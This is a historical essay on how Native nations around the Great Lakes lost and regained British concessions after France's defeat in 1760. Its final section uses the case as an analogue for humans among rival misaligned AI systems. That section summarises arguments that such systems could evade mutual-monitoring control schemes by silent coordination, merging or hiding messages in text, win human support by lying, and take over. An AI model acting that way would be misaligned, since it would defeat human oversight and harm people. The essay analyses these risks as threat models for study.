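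The Shawnees were in roughly this position after 1770. In the 1750s they had taken their grievance against South Carolina to the French. Now they could only complain to Johnson, who served the same king as the settlers, or fight alongside whatever allies he had left them.

The example makes enforcement look easier than it was, because Britain may not have been able to keep settlers out however much it was willing to spend. Even while France held Canada, colonists had pushed Delawares and Shawnees out of their eastern homelands. The example also treats Britain as a single decision-maker that suffers the harm itself. Frontier families suffered most of it, while speculators in Williamsburg and Philadelphia stood to gain from the land and ministers in London were thinking mainly about taxes. If France had kept Canada, the ministers would have had a stronger reason to act, but they would still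 have needed a way to make Virginians obey.

### The Proclamation in Canadian law

The Proclamation's rule that only the Crown could buy Native land outlasted the line. In what became Canada, the Crown went on buying land at meetings with Native nations. In May 1784 the Mississaugas sold it about three million acres north of Lakes Ontario and Erie for £1,180, and the governor set aside part of this land for Mohawks who had fought for Britain and lost their homes. The price suggests that the rule protected the Crown from competing buyers at least as well as it protected the sellers. The United States adopted much the same rule. In 1790 Congress restricted private dealings in Native land, and in 1823 the Supreme Court held that private buyers could not get valid title from Native nations.

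In Canada the Proclamation still has legal force. The government reprinted it in the Revised Statutes of 1985, and under section 25 of the constitution's Charter of Rights, courts may not use the Charter to take away rights that the Proclamation recognised. In 1980 about a thousand Indigenous activists had travelled to Ottawa by train to demand constitutional protection of their rights. Borrows treats the Proclamation as half of a treaty that was completed at Niagara.

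Judges have read the Proclamation both narrowly and generously. In 1888 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, traced Ojibwe land rights in Ontario to the Proclamation, but held that those rights depended on the sovereign's goodwill. In *Guerin* (1984) the Supreme Court of Canada held that because only the Crown could buy a nation's land, the Crown had a duty to act in that nation's interest. The government had to pay damages to the Musqueam of Vancouver for leasing their land on bad terms.

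This is the strongest argument against calling the Proclamation a failure, and it matters a good deal to nations in Canada that never ceded their land. The Musqueam could sue the Crown and win, while the Shawnees had no court that would rule against the Crown over Dunmore's actions. But the ruling came more than two centuries after the promise, and other Indigenous land rights in Canada rest on different grounds. In 2014 the Supreme Court declared for the first time that a nation held title to a particular territory. It ruled for the Tsilhqot'in of British Columbia, mainly because they had occupied the land before Britain claimed it.

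## How fast concessions lapsed, and whether the end of rivalry was the cause

Within six months of the French surrender on 8 September 1760, Amherst had restricted gunpowder and cut presents, but formal protection for land beyond the mountains lasted until 1768. The table shows the number of months from the surrender to the withdrawal of each concession. "Treaty status" means Britain's recognition of the nations as peoples it had to make agreements with, rather than as subjects.

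| Concession | Withdrawn | Months | Restored | Lost again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder and lead | 2 November 1760, when Amherst advised giving as little as possible | 2 | Gradually, as trade reopened from 1764 to 1766 | No general restriction before 1775 |
| Presents | 22 February 1761, when Amherst wrote to Johnson | 5 | July 1764, at Niagara | Fixed budgets limited them from 1768, but they continued |
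| Removal of troops | Expected on the Ohio from 1758 but not carried out; on 12 August 1761 Bouquet ordered a new post at Sandusky | 11 | In part: most posts from April 1768, Fort Pitt in autumn 1772 | Early 1774, when Dunmore's agent took over Fort Pitt |
| Treaty status | 10 February 1763, when France ceded the country and "their inhabitants" | 29 | July 1764, at Niagara | Not formally before 1775, though Dunmore dictated terms to the Shawnees in October 1774 |
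| Land boundary | October and November 1768, at Hard Labour and Fort Stanwix | 97–98 | 1774, north of the Ohio only, by the Quebec Act | Still law when war began in 1775 |

Amherst could stop powder and presents by writing a letter, while moving the boundary took a decision in London, two large councils and more than £10,000. Still, Native land was less secure than the eight years suggest. Settlers had reached Redstone Creek by 1761, before the king had set any boundary, and the mountain boundary he later set lasted only five years.

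The quickest losses were also the easiest to reverse. Gage could restore presents by letting Johnson buy goods, but nobody was likely to return a hunting ground once families had cleared farms on it. A village leader near Detroit might reasonably have concluded from the presents he received in 1766 that his people had recovered most of what they had lost, but those presents would have been a poor guide to the Shawnees' prospects.

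The removal of troops is harder to classify. The Ohio nations wanted the army gone in 1758, but by 1772 its soldiers were among the few people who had tried to evict settlers.

All these dates fall after the French surrender, but that is weak evidence that the surrender caused the losses. Britain's debts, Amherst's opinions and the growth of the colonies could all have produced a similar sequence.

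### The Augusta congress

The Southeast is a useful comparison because Britain faced much the same change there. The Creeks had traded and made alliances with Britain, France and Spain before 1760, according to the Digital Library of Georgia. The Treaty of Paris removed both of Britain's rivals from the region, since Spain gave up Florida. If losing its rivals was enough to make Britain stop giving presents, the Creeks and their neighbours should have lost theirs too.

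On 16 March 1763, almost two months before the siege of Detroit, Lord Egremont ordered the southern governors to hold a council with the Creeks, Choctaws, Cherokees, Chickasaws and Catawbas. His letter, reproduced in the online collection Documenting the American South, shows that he expected the departure of the French and Spanish to alarm these nations. French and Spanish officials had long told them that Britain planned to wipe them out and take their land, and would start by expelling its rivals. Egremont told the governors to avoid any expression that might "point out the Dependance of the Indians upon Us".

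Egremont instructed the governors to forgive past offences and to promise plentiful trade and fair treatment. If the nations wanted the forts in their country destroyed, he expected the king to agree to any reasonable request. The king had already bought £4,000 to £5,000 worth of goods for them. Amherst, meanwhile, refused even the small yearly allowance for presents that Bouquet had proposed in January.

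The council met at Augusta, Georgia, that November. According to NCpedia, 25 chiefs and 700 warriors signed a treaty after six days of speeches, food, drink and presents. News of the Royal Proclamation had not yet reached America, according to Chickasaw.tv, which also describes complaints about settlers and too many traders. The Catawbas received a reservation of 225 square miles, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Augusta*. NCpedia gives about 15 square miles, probably a mistake for 15 miles square.

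Presents did not restore these nations' old bargaining position. Before the war, the Creeks had been able to play the empires against each other. In their report, in MosaicNC, the British governors wrote that the Creeks had offered to enlarge Georgia after the king pardoned them for killing colonists. A Chickasaw leader warned privately that more important Creek chiefs, who were absent, would not confirm the offer. The governors also wanted to supply the Choctaws through Mobile, so that goods for the Choctaws would no longer have to cross Creek country and the Choctaws could serve as "a very useful Check" on the Creeks.

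The promise of trade was also weak. South Carolina law still prevented traders from going to the Cherokees, and the governors admitted that they had "no coercive power over Traders". Presents continued on a smaller scale. In a 1766 letter reprinted in Detour Through History's *Letter from Alexander Cameron* (2022), a British agent reported that a colleague had spent £600 in colonial currency, worth much less than sterling, on small presents and provisions.

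Augusta is still strong evidence that the end of rivalry did not force Britain to cut presents. Egremont knew that the French and Spanish were leaving, and he gave their departure as a reason to spend more. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ministers may have thought the southern nations more dangerous than those around the lakes. Spain was about to take over the land across the Mississippi, and the colonies had recently fought the Cherokees.

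### War debt, Amherst and settlers

Britain came out of the war heavily in debt. According to an article on Brewminate, a history site, Britain's spending in America from 1756 to 1763 was its greatest there before the War of Independence. If debt was the main cause of the losses, Britain should have cut presents in the south as well, and kept them low for as long as the debt lasted. The end of rivalry would not explain another round of cuts years later, when France's position had not changed.

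Britain's war debt can explain only some of the lapsed concessions. Ministers were already borrowing in 1758, when they still wanted the Ohio nations' goodwill. Egremont bought presents for the southern nations just after the war, and Johnson gave large ones at Niagara in 1764, while Britain was still in debt. Amherst restricted powder because Native people could no longer get it elsewhere, and he did not mention its price. But the withdrawal of commissaries and garrisons in 1768 looks much more like an attempt to save money. The debt gave ministers a motive to save, and the French surrender made Amherst think he could do so safely.

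Amherst's behavior before the surrender suggests that his character was not the cause. He took Six Nations warriors with him to Montreal, though he thought little of their help, and restricted gunpowder only after the city had fallen. His need for allies had probably changed much more than his opinions.

Amherst's character better explains why the southern nations, with whom Egremont had ordered a council, received presents while those in the north went without. It also better explains why presents returned on a large scale within nine months of his departure, though by then Pontiac's War had given any commander a reason to resume them. Many officers shared his view of presents, so the Great Lakes nations might have faced some cuts under any commander. But one who listened to Campbell, Gladwin and Bouquet might have made smaller cuts and perhaps avoided the war.

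Settlers had been taking Native land long before 1760. If they were the main cause, the nations nearest the colonies should have lost the most, whether or not France was nearby. The record of land losses fits this well. Colonists had displaced Delawares in the east while France still held Canada, and after the war the Cherokees and Shawnees lost far more than the Odawas did. In a 1766 speech held by the Clements Library, the Cherokees complained that families from North Carolina and Virginia had settled on much of their best land, some within a day's march of Cherokee towns. The Cherokees said they would mark a boundary themselves if the British would not help.

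Settlers' demand for land does not explain why an officer would refuse gunpowder to a hunter who lived hundreds of miles from the nearest farm. France had also limited where settlers could go. In the 1750s French soldiers and their Native allies kept most colonists east of the mountains, and the road that Forbes built to drive out the French later brought settlers west. The demand for land was older than the French defeat, but the defeat removed one of the main obstacles to meeting it.

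### Spanish Louisiana

Native nations near the Mississippi still had some choice after 1763. Spain took several years to establish control of Louisiana, and French traders kept doing business there, including from their new settlement at St Louis. Unveiling Memories' *Indian Nations, Europeans, Africans and Americans in Spanish Arkansas* describes peoples whose alliances and trade agreements depended on which side of the river they were on and what was advantageous at the time.

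If this choice gave them leverage, British officials should have been more generous near the Mississippi than around Detroit. They did spend heavily on presents in the Illinois country, which partly supports this. But Gage's army struggled to reach the area, so he may have been paying for peace rather than outbidding the French traders across the river.

Natchez, farther down the river, is a counterexample. In 1770 about thirty Choctaws broke into the English warehouse there and took all the goods and horses. In a passage quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 101*, the historian Daniel Usner reports that one settler blamed rum and the English commandant's broken promises of presents. The presence of a Spanish colony across the river had not made the commandant keep his word to the Choctaws.

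The competition may have helped nations on the Spanish side more. English traders crossed the river with more and better goods to sell, and Spanish officials asked their superiors for money and men to resist these traders. For nations on the British side, Louisiana was more an alternative market than an alternative ally. Spain did not want to fight Britain for the Ohio country, and Louisiana could hardly supply itself. The Shawnees hoped for Spanish and French help in 1768, but this did not stop the sale of their hunting grounds.

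### Competition for allies after 1775

When war broke out between Britain and its colonies in 1775, Native nations again had two powers competing for their goodwill. The Continental Congress, the assembly of the rebelling colonies, wanted them to stay out of the war. Mortimer's thesis *Pageants of Sovereignty* (2013) describes how Congress sent envoys within weeks of meeting and made treaties of neutrality at Albany and Fort Pitt. A year after Dunmore had forced the Shawnees to give up Kentucky, the colonists needed peace on the Ohio.

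In June 1776 twenty-four Haudenosaunee chiefs and warriors visited Congress in Philadelphia. They exchanged assurances of friendship with its president, John Hancock, and named him Karanduaan, or "Great Tree". Like Pennsylvania at Easton in 1758, Congress mainly wanted to keep the warriors from helping its enemy. The courtesy was shallow, and within a month the Declaration of Independence referred to "merciless Indian Savages".

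Mortimer argues that British ministers were not yet actively trying to recruit Native warriors in 1776, though some officials had suggested it. But British agents were already delivering supplies. In an account probably from that year, reproduced by Documenting the American South, one agent describes taking ammunition to the Cherokees and arranging supplies for the Creeks. A Cherokee leader told him that poor old men had sold the nation's land and that his young men were determined to have it back, which Amherst would have seen as a strong reason to withhold powder in 1760.

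British spending on Native people later rose well above what officials had planned. In 1764 the Board of Trade expected its whole system for managing Indian affairs to cost about £20,000 a year. In 1781 supporting Native people at Fort Niagara alone cost £100,000, according to a passage by the historian Wayne Lee reprinted in Flintlock and Tomahawk's *The cost of Indians* (2023). Lee also cites an estimate that provisions for Native people at Niagara, Detroit and Michilimackinac cost more than Canada's entire military establishment, not counting the army's own food. At Detroit the British were supplying about 5,000 people, according to NPS History's *George Rogers Clark*, though that number includes soldiers, officials and prisoners.

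Britain probably spent most of this money to feed Native people and field warriors, rather than to outbid Congress. After an American army invaded Six Nations country in 1779, about 5,000 Native people camped around Niagara needed food. Nearly 3,000 warriors set out from the fort there in seventy-five war parties during the first ten months of 1781. Competition also did not guarantee supplies everywhere. In East Florida, many Seminoles came to help the British, but officials had too little to give them and sent them away.

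A British despatch written after 1830, in the Toronto Public Library's digital archive, traces the custom of present-giving to the military aid that Britain "anxiously sought" in 1777 and 1812. It leaves out everything Onontio and Johnson had done, but it fairly describes when Britain needed help most.

Britain spent far more on Native allies after 1775, even though it had not paid off its debts and the colonies had more settlers than before. That rise is still difficult to explain without a rival. The neutrality treaties are better evidence than the bills from Niagara that each side valued keeping the nations from joining the other, because Congress asked them only to stay out of the war. Spending figures for 1775 and 1776 would test this more directly than those for 1781.

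Together with the Augusta congress, this evidence suggests that the end of French rivalry allowed Amherst to make the cuts of 1760 and 1761 but did not force him to. He probably would not have made them if hunters could have turned to a French storehouse instead. The end of the rivalry mattered less for land, because most of the pressure came from settlers, and a French presence could only have slowed them.

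### Monteiro's theory of minor powers without a sponsor

Political scientists have asked a similar question about the years after the Cold War, when the United States was the only great power. William Wohlforth argued that this world would be peaceful, because no state could hope to defeat the United States and most would side with it. Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12) that Wohlforth had concentrated on the strongest states. War between great powers is impossible when there is only one, but that power may fight weaker states more often.

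The argument is that when there are several great powers, a weak state threatened by one can look to another for protection, so the first has to consider the risk of a larger war. When there is only one great power, the weak state has no one to turn to. Most weak states will then give way, but some will refuse, perhaps because they have a hostile neighbour allied with the great power or because they find their present position intolerable. Monteiro calls the states that refuse "recalcitrant minor powers".

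Four conditions put them in what he calls "extreme self-help". No authority stands above the states, they cannot be sure what the great power intends, they are too weak to deter it, and they have no sponsor. They therefore try to arm themselves. The great power sees this as a threat and demands that they stop, but a state that obeys remains defenceless. The great power may attack before the weaker state has finished arming. War can also begin when a minor power makes a small gain, such as seizing territory, without knowing whether the great power will tolerate it.

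Monteiro cites Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which brought war with an American-led coalition. Afterwards the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said that none of it would have happened if the Soviets had still been Iraq's patron. Monteiro also compares time spent at war. Great powers were at war for 18 per cent of their years between 1816 and 1945, and 16 per cent during the Cold War. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 per cent, but that figure comes from only four wars, all fought by one country. Wohlforth (2012) nonetheless called the article a "brilliant effort" and accepted that his own earlier argument was incomplete.

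Much of this resembles the situation around the Great Lakes in 1763. The nations there could not be sure what Britain intended, and they failed to win France as a sponsor. As Monteiro would expect, some people, including most of the Six Nations, accommodated Britain, while others resisted.

But the nations attacked first, while their supplies of powder were under threat. Under Monteiro's main argument, Britain would have attacked to stop them from arming. The nations' attack was closer to two examples that he mentions in passing, Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. In both cases the weaker side knew it was weaker but found peace on the existing terms unacceptable. Pontiac's followers may have been more hopeful of winning.

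The Southeast fits the part of the theory about uncertainty. Egremont tried to calm the nations' fears before Britain took over the French and Spanish forts, and the large southern nations did not join a general war against Britain in 1763. They might have stayed at peace with Britain anyway, because the Creeks and Cherokees were close to fighting each other. The Cherokees' war with Britain had begun while France still held Louisiana, so a possible sponsor had not kept them at peace.

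The theory also suggests that the end of rivalry should have made war with Britain more frequent, but a rough count gives little support for this. Britain and France were at war in North America during 33 of the 72 years from 1689 to 1760, or 46 per cent. From 1761 to 1774, Britain or its colonies fought major campaigns against nations of the lakes or the Ohio in three years (1763, 1764 and 1774), or 21 per cent. The share rises to 36 per cent if Pontiac's War is counted until his formal peace in 1766. Not every nation fought in every imperial war, and the later period is short. Monteiro also says he is tracing how wars begin, not ranking international systems by how peaceful they are. Still, Anglo-French rivalry had brought many of these nations frequent war as well as presents.

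Applying the theory here raises a more basic difficulty. Britain was the only empire left around the lakes, but it was not the world's only great power, since France and Spain could still fight it in Europe and at sea. Britain also claimed to rule the land where the nations lived, and Monteiro writes that his theory "should not be expected to account for imperial systems", because it concerns legally equal states. His later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, makes its claims about a nuclear world, in which a weak state might hope to acquire a weapon that would deter any attacker, and the Native nations had nothing comparable.

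## The case as an analogue for people among rival AI systems

Some people who study advanced AI expect several powerful systems to exist at once, perhaps all of them misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. While such systems competed, people might still do fairly well. A system might need human labour, legal permission or access to power stations, and might pay people not to help its rivals. People would then have some of the leverage that Native nations had while Britain and France were rivals. They could lose it if one system defeated the others, or if the systems reached a settlement.

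Nobody has observed how people fare among rival AI systems, so optimists and pessimists both argue from history, and pessimists often cite colonisation.

### Native nations in arguments about AI

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines obeyed the law. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post on the LessWrong forum, quotes a passage in which he compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If the machines used the same law among themselves as with people, human savings could pay for a comfortable life.

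The post's answer is that AI systems may not need law to keep the peace among themselves, because they could merge. Suppose that *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how well an outcome serves each of two systems. They could build a successor that maximises

*wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that they settle by bargaining, and then hand over their resources to it. Human interests do not appear in that sum unless one of the systems already cared about them.

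In a 2019 comment under the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed and offered a historical comparison. He imagined a Native American prophet who thinks as Hanson does and tells his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that keeps the peace among Europeans. Kokotajlo thought this advice would have been disastrous. Europeans fought each other constantly, he wrote, yet managed to divide much of the world between them. He expected rival AI systems to reach a similar deal that left people out.

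Native leaders around the Great Lakes did much of what the prophet recommends, and it worked for decades. They made treaties, kept records of them and played Britain and France off against each other. Kokotajlo is right that it ended badly, but the two empires fought over the region until Britain took Canada by force; they never divided it peacefully. His other examples, including the division of Africa and the Boxer Rebellion in China, fit his argument better.

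Kokotajlo returned to the comparison in *Linkpost*, a 2022 discussion of Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. Hanson had called it implausible that all AI systems would merge to defeat the checks that competition provides. Kokotajlo asked in reply which coalitions were likely. People and most of the systems might combine against one remaining system, but the winners could then turn on another member. As the systems grew stronger, people would become less useful to any coalition. He also thought a system might win human support more easily with lies than with honest promises.

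A sceptic in the thread objected to Kokotajlo's remark that humans had ganged up on horses, pointing out that horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society as servants. Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an imaginary island that admits European traders and workers from 1500. Atlanteans may use European weapons, but their religion forbids them to learn how the weapons work. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the economy. Kokotajlo found it very hard to believe that the Atlanteans would still be in control just because the Europeans had arrived as servants.

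Native nations in the 1760s resembled the Atlanteans in one respect, since they used guns but depended on Europeans for powder. But around the Great Lakes they still far outnumbered the newcomers, which helped them capture eight forts.

### Whether rival systems would combine

The 2023 post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives the fullest version of the colonial argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The post criticises a plan to control misaligned systems by having them supervise each other and rewarding each for reporting the others.

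The post describes several ways the systems might evade this. Very capable systems might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without discussion. They might agree to build a joint successor, as in the merger above. They might also hide messages in ordinary text, where human supervisors could not detect them.

However, the post's main argument does not depend on these techniques. Powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together even when they hate each other, and the post attributes this to how much more easily the powerful communicate with each other. In its example, a member of a pre-industrial tribe offers local knowledge to one of two hostile industrial nations in return for protection. The two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. The nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in other negotiations.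 Its enemy works out what is happening and makes a better offer, and the two nations settle at the tribe's expense.

The end of French rule supports part of this. Vaudreuil and Amherst negotiated the surrender of Montreal without any Native representative, and diplomats in Paris then transferred Native land without asking its owners. But in the decades before, Native leaders were much better informed than the schemer in the story. At Easton in 1758, Thomas King knew which land the Six Nations thought they had sold four years earlier, and Pennsylvania's governor took the chiefs' advice on what to ask of the Ohio nations. Better communication also failed to bring Britain and France to a lasting agreement.

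A commenter under the post similarly objects that colonisers mostly raced and fought each other while various peoples picked sides, with varied results. The commenter suggests that the Cherokees fared better than the Susquehannocks and Pequots partly because of the allies they chose. The Susquehannocks are a doubtful example, at least for the 1760s. Those whom the Paxton Boys murdered were at peace with Pennsylvania, but this ally could not protect them because it could not control its own colonists.

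The same commenter expects systems that partly share human aims to form a coalition around people, much as the Allies formed one against the Axis powers. These systems would value people for more than keeping them from a rival, so the friendship might outlast the rivalry. But they would need power as well as goodwill. The French in the Illinois country had ties of this sort with many Native nations, but in 1763 they could offer little besides letters and news.

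Other objections concern the systems themselves. One commenter argues that engineers could give a system one short request at a time, without telling it who sent the request or letting it remember earlier ones. Such a system would have little chance to conspire, but a system that ran long projects would need some memory. Commenters on the merger proposal doubt that AI systems would cooperate easily. A program that can copy itself anywhere may be harder to punish for breaking an agreement than a person, and rival systems would still have to agree on how to share the gains.

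People could lose control even if the systems never combined. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the total power that misaligned systems gain, which could leave people with almost none while the systems still competed. Similarly, Delawares in the east lost their land to colonists while France still held Canada.

### Victory or settlement

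The Anglo-French rivalry in the Great Lakes ended because Britain won. In his comment, Kokotajlo instead expects the rivals to make a deal and both survive, which might leave people with more leverage than a victory by one side would.

After 1760 Amherst saw little risk that Native nations would join France, but two AI systems that had agreed to stop bidding for human help would each still have to allow for the other breaking the agreement. In the bargaining example, Britain valued an alliance at 100, of which 70 was denial value, the value of keeping the ally from its rival. If the AI systems' agreement had a one-in-five chance of failing, 14 of that 70 would remain. The alliance would then be worth 44, and an even split would give the weaker party 22, instead of the 15 it gets after one rival's victory.

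If the two AI systems merged, people would lose even that remaining leverage, because there would no longer be two systems. For people, a merger would resemble the British victory more than a treaty between rivals, although neither system would have lost.

Helping the eventual winner might not protect people either. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 Native allies captured the Aztec capital in 1521. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies. Mohawks had likewise fought for Britain against France, but Amherst then ordered his officers to try Mohawks under British military law.

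### How leverage was lost and regained

Amherst restricted powder once Native people could no longer get it elsewhere. An AI system without rivals could similarly restrict software, medicines or anything else people depended on it for. Most Native hunters had lost the skill of bow hunting, and people who had left skilled work to AI systems might also struggle to resume it.

Promises about land failed more slowly, partly because no second power made Britain keep them. A comment under *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* illustrates the problem with an example in which country A has a 90 per cent chance of conquering country B in a war that would be costly for both. They agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, and A takes over B on nine of the ten results. If B wins the roll and nobody can enforce the agreement, A can go to war anyway. Agreeing to the roll would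 then raise B's overall chance of losing everything from 90 to 99 per cent.

The case gives mixed support to Hanson's hope that law would protect the weaker side. The rule that only the Crown could buy Native land eventually helped the Musqueam win damages. But Johnson also followed that rule in 1768, when he bought the Shawnees' hunting grounds from the Six Nations. People living under AI systems' laws could have secure property rights on paper and still lose their property if the systems decided who owned it.

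Native nations regained some leverage by fighting. Simon Goldstein's philosophy paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines why people and AI systems of roughly equal power might fight even though both would do better to bargain. For example, they might disagree about who would win. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be common, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there are no past wars between people and AI to learn from. He thinks people may be overconfident and assume that AI systems will always obey.

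The war of 1763 improved Native nations' terms because Amherst had underestimated them and the British government learned that he was wrong. People would gain in the same way only if the AI systems underestimated them. If people underestimated the AI systems, they would be in Amherst's position, not Pontiac's. A system that judged human strength accurately would have nothing to learn from a war. It might offer reasonable terms from the start or, if the threat really was small, very little.

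Goldstein also describes how a side that is losing strength relative to its rival may attack while it still can, because it cannot trust the rival to keep a bargain later. In his main example, AI systems become stronger as developers use more data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as the systems help to improve themselves. Native nations were in a comparable position before Pontiac's War, when powder was scarce and the British were building more forts, and they attacked before their position worsened.

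A war can have limits if both sides recognise them. These limits often follow what Goldstein, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, calls focal points, which are conspicuous dividing lines, such as shorelines, that each side expects the other to respect. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own to protect, so Goldstein suggests giving them a territory, perhaps Antarctica, to create a border to respect. The Proclamation Line also followed a conspicuous feature, a mountain crest, but Britain could not stop settlers from crossing it. A border agreed with one AI system might fail in the same way if that system could not control other systems or its own copies.

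### Conditions that would have to carry over

Britain restored concessions after the war partly because it still wanted furs and peace. An AI system might not need anything that people produce. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo says that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If so, *V*, the value of the alliance in the bargaining example, would be zero. People would then get a positive payment only if the harm they could do was greater than what they would lose by fighting. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, which would give both sides more to lose from war.

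How the weaker party is treated also depends on what the stronger party wants. Fur traders needed the Odawas to stay where they were, while settlers wanted the Shawnees gone. An AI system that depended on human skills might therefore treat people much as Britain treated the Odawas. For a system that mainly needed land for data centres and power stations, the Shawnees would be the better comparison.

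The weaker party must also be able to impose costs, and Goldstein's model shows how its share depends on this. Two sides divide resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction *d* and gives the rest to the winner. If the weaker side wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to it on average and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the stronger side. Both do at least as well from peace if the weaker side's share is between

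*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.2, that range runs from 8 to 28 per cent. If *p* and *d* both fall to 0.01, it runs from about 1 to 2 per cent, so peace is still possible, but the weaker side would get almost nothing from it.

Goldstein does not apply the model to systems vastly stronger than people. He compares that case to humans stepping on ant-hills, where the humans lose nothing. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and his co-authors made a related point in 2025, that negotiation depends on a balance of power. Such a balance existed around the lakes in 1763, because Britain had few soldiers in the region and could not easily send more.

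People have an advantage that Native nations lacked, because they build the AI systems and can decide early on what those systems control. Kokotajlo accepted in the 2022 thread that this is a huge advantage, but he thought people would waste it unless they gave the systems the right aims or limited what the systems could do.

The nations also needed time to organise. About thirty months passed between Amherst's first restriction on powder and the attack on Detroit, and an attempt to unite the nations failed in that time. Goldstein warns that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds and that their abilities may grow abruptly, so people might have much less time. People might also have to organise through communication networks that the AI systems could read. British officers intercepted one war belt in 1763, but many others got through.

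### One case chosen in hindsight

In his essay on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, Kokotajlo cautioned that he was no historian and that one set of cases proved nothing about AI, though he found it suggestive. The same caution applies to the Great Lakes. Anyone who chooses this case to illustrate the end of a rivalry already knows that France left and Britain cut presents to Native nations soon afterwards. Since the case is chosen because it closely matches the argument, that match is weak evidence.

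Other examples would suggest other lessons. Someone who wanted to reassure people about the end of AI rivalry could start with the Comanches, whose power grew for decades after France gave up Louisiana, or with Augusta in 1763, when British ministers responded to their rivals' departure by sending the southern nations more presents.

A single case can still count against a sweeping claim. Pontiac's War shows that a weaker party can sometimes recover concessions without a second power behind it, and Amherst's cuts show that a stronger party may withdraw concessions even when they are fairly cheap. Historians can also learn motives from letters that they could not establish from dates alone. Amherst wrote that powder was no longer available elsewhere, which is direct evidence that losing the French alternative affected British policy.

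But historians cannot tell from one case how often the end of a rivalry hurts the weaker party. To estimate that, they would first have to list peoples who lived between rival powers, and only then look at what became of them. The list would have to include rivalries that ended in a settlement, since that is the outcome Kokotajlo predicts for AI in his comment.
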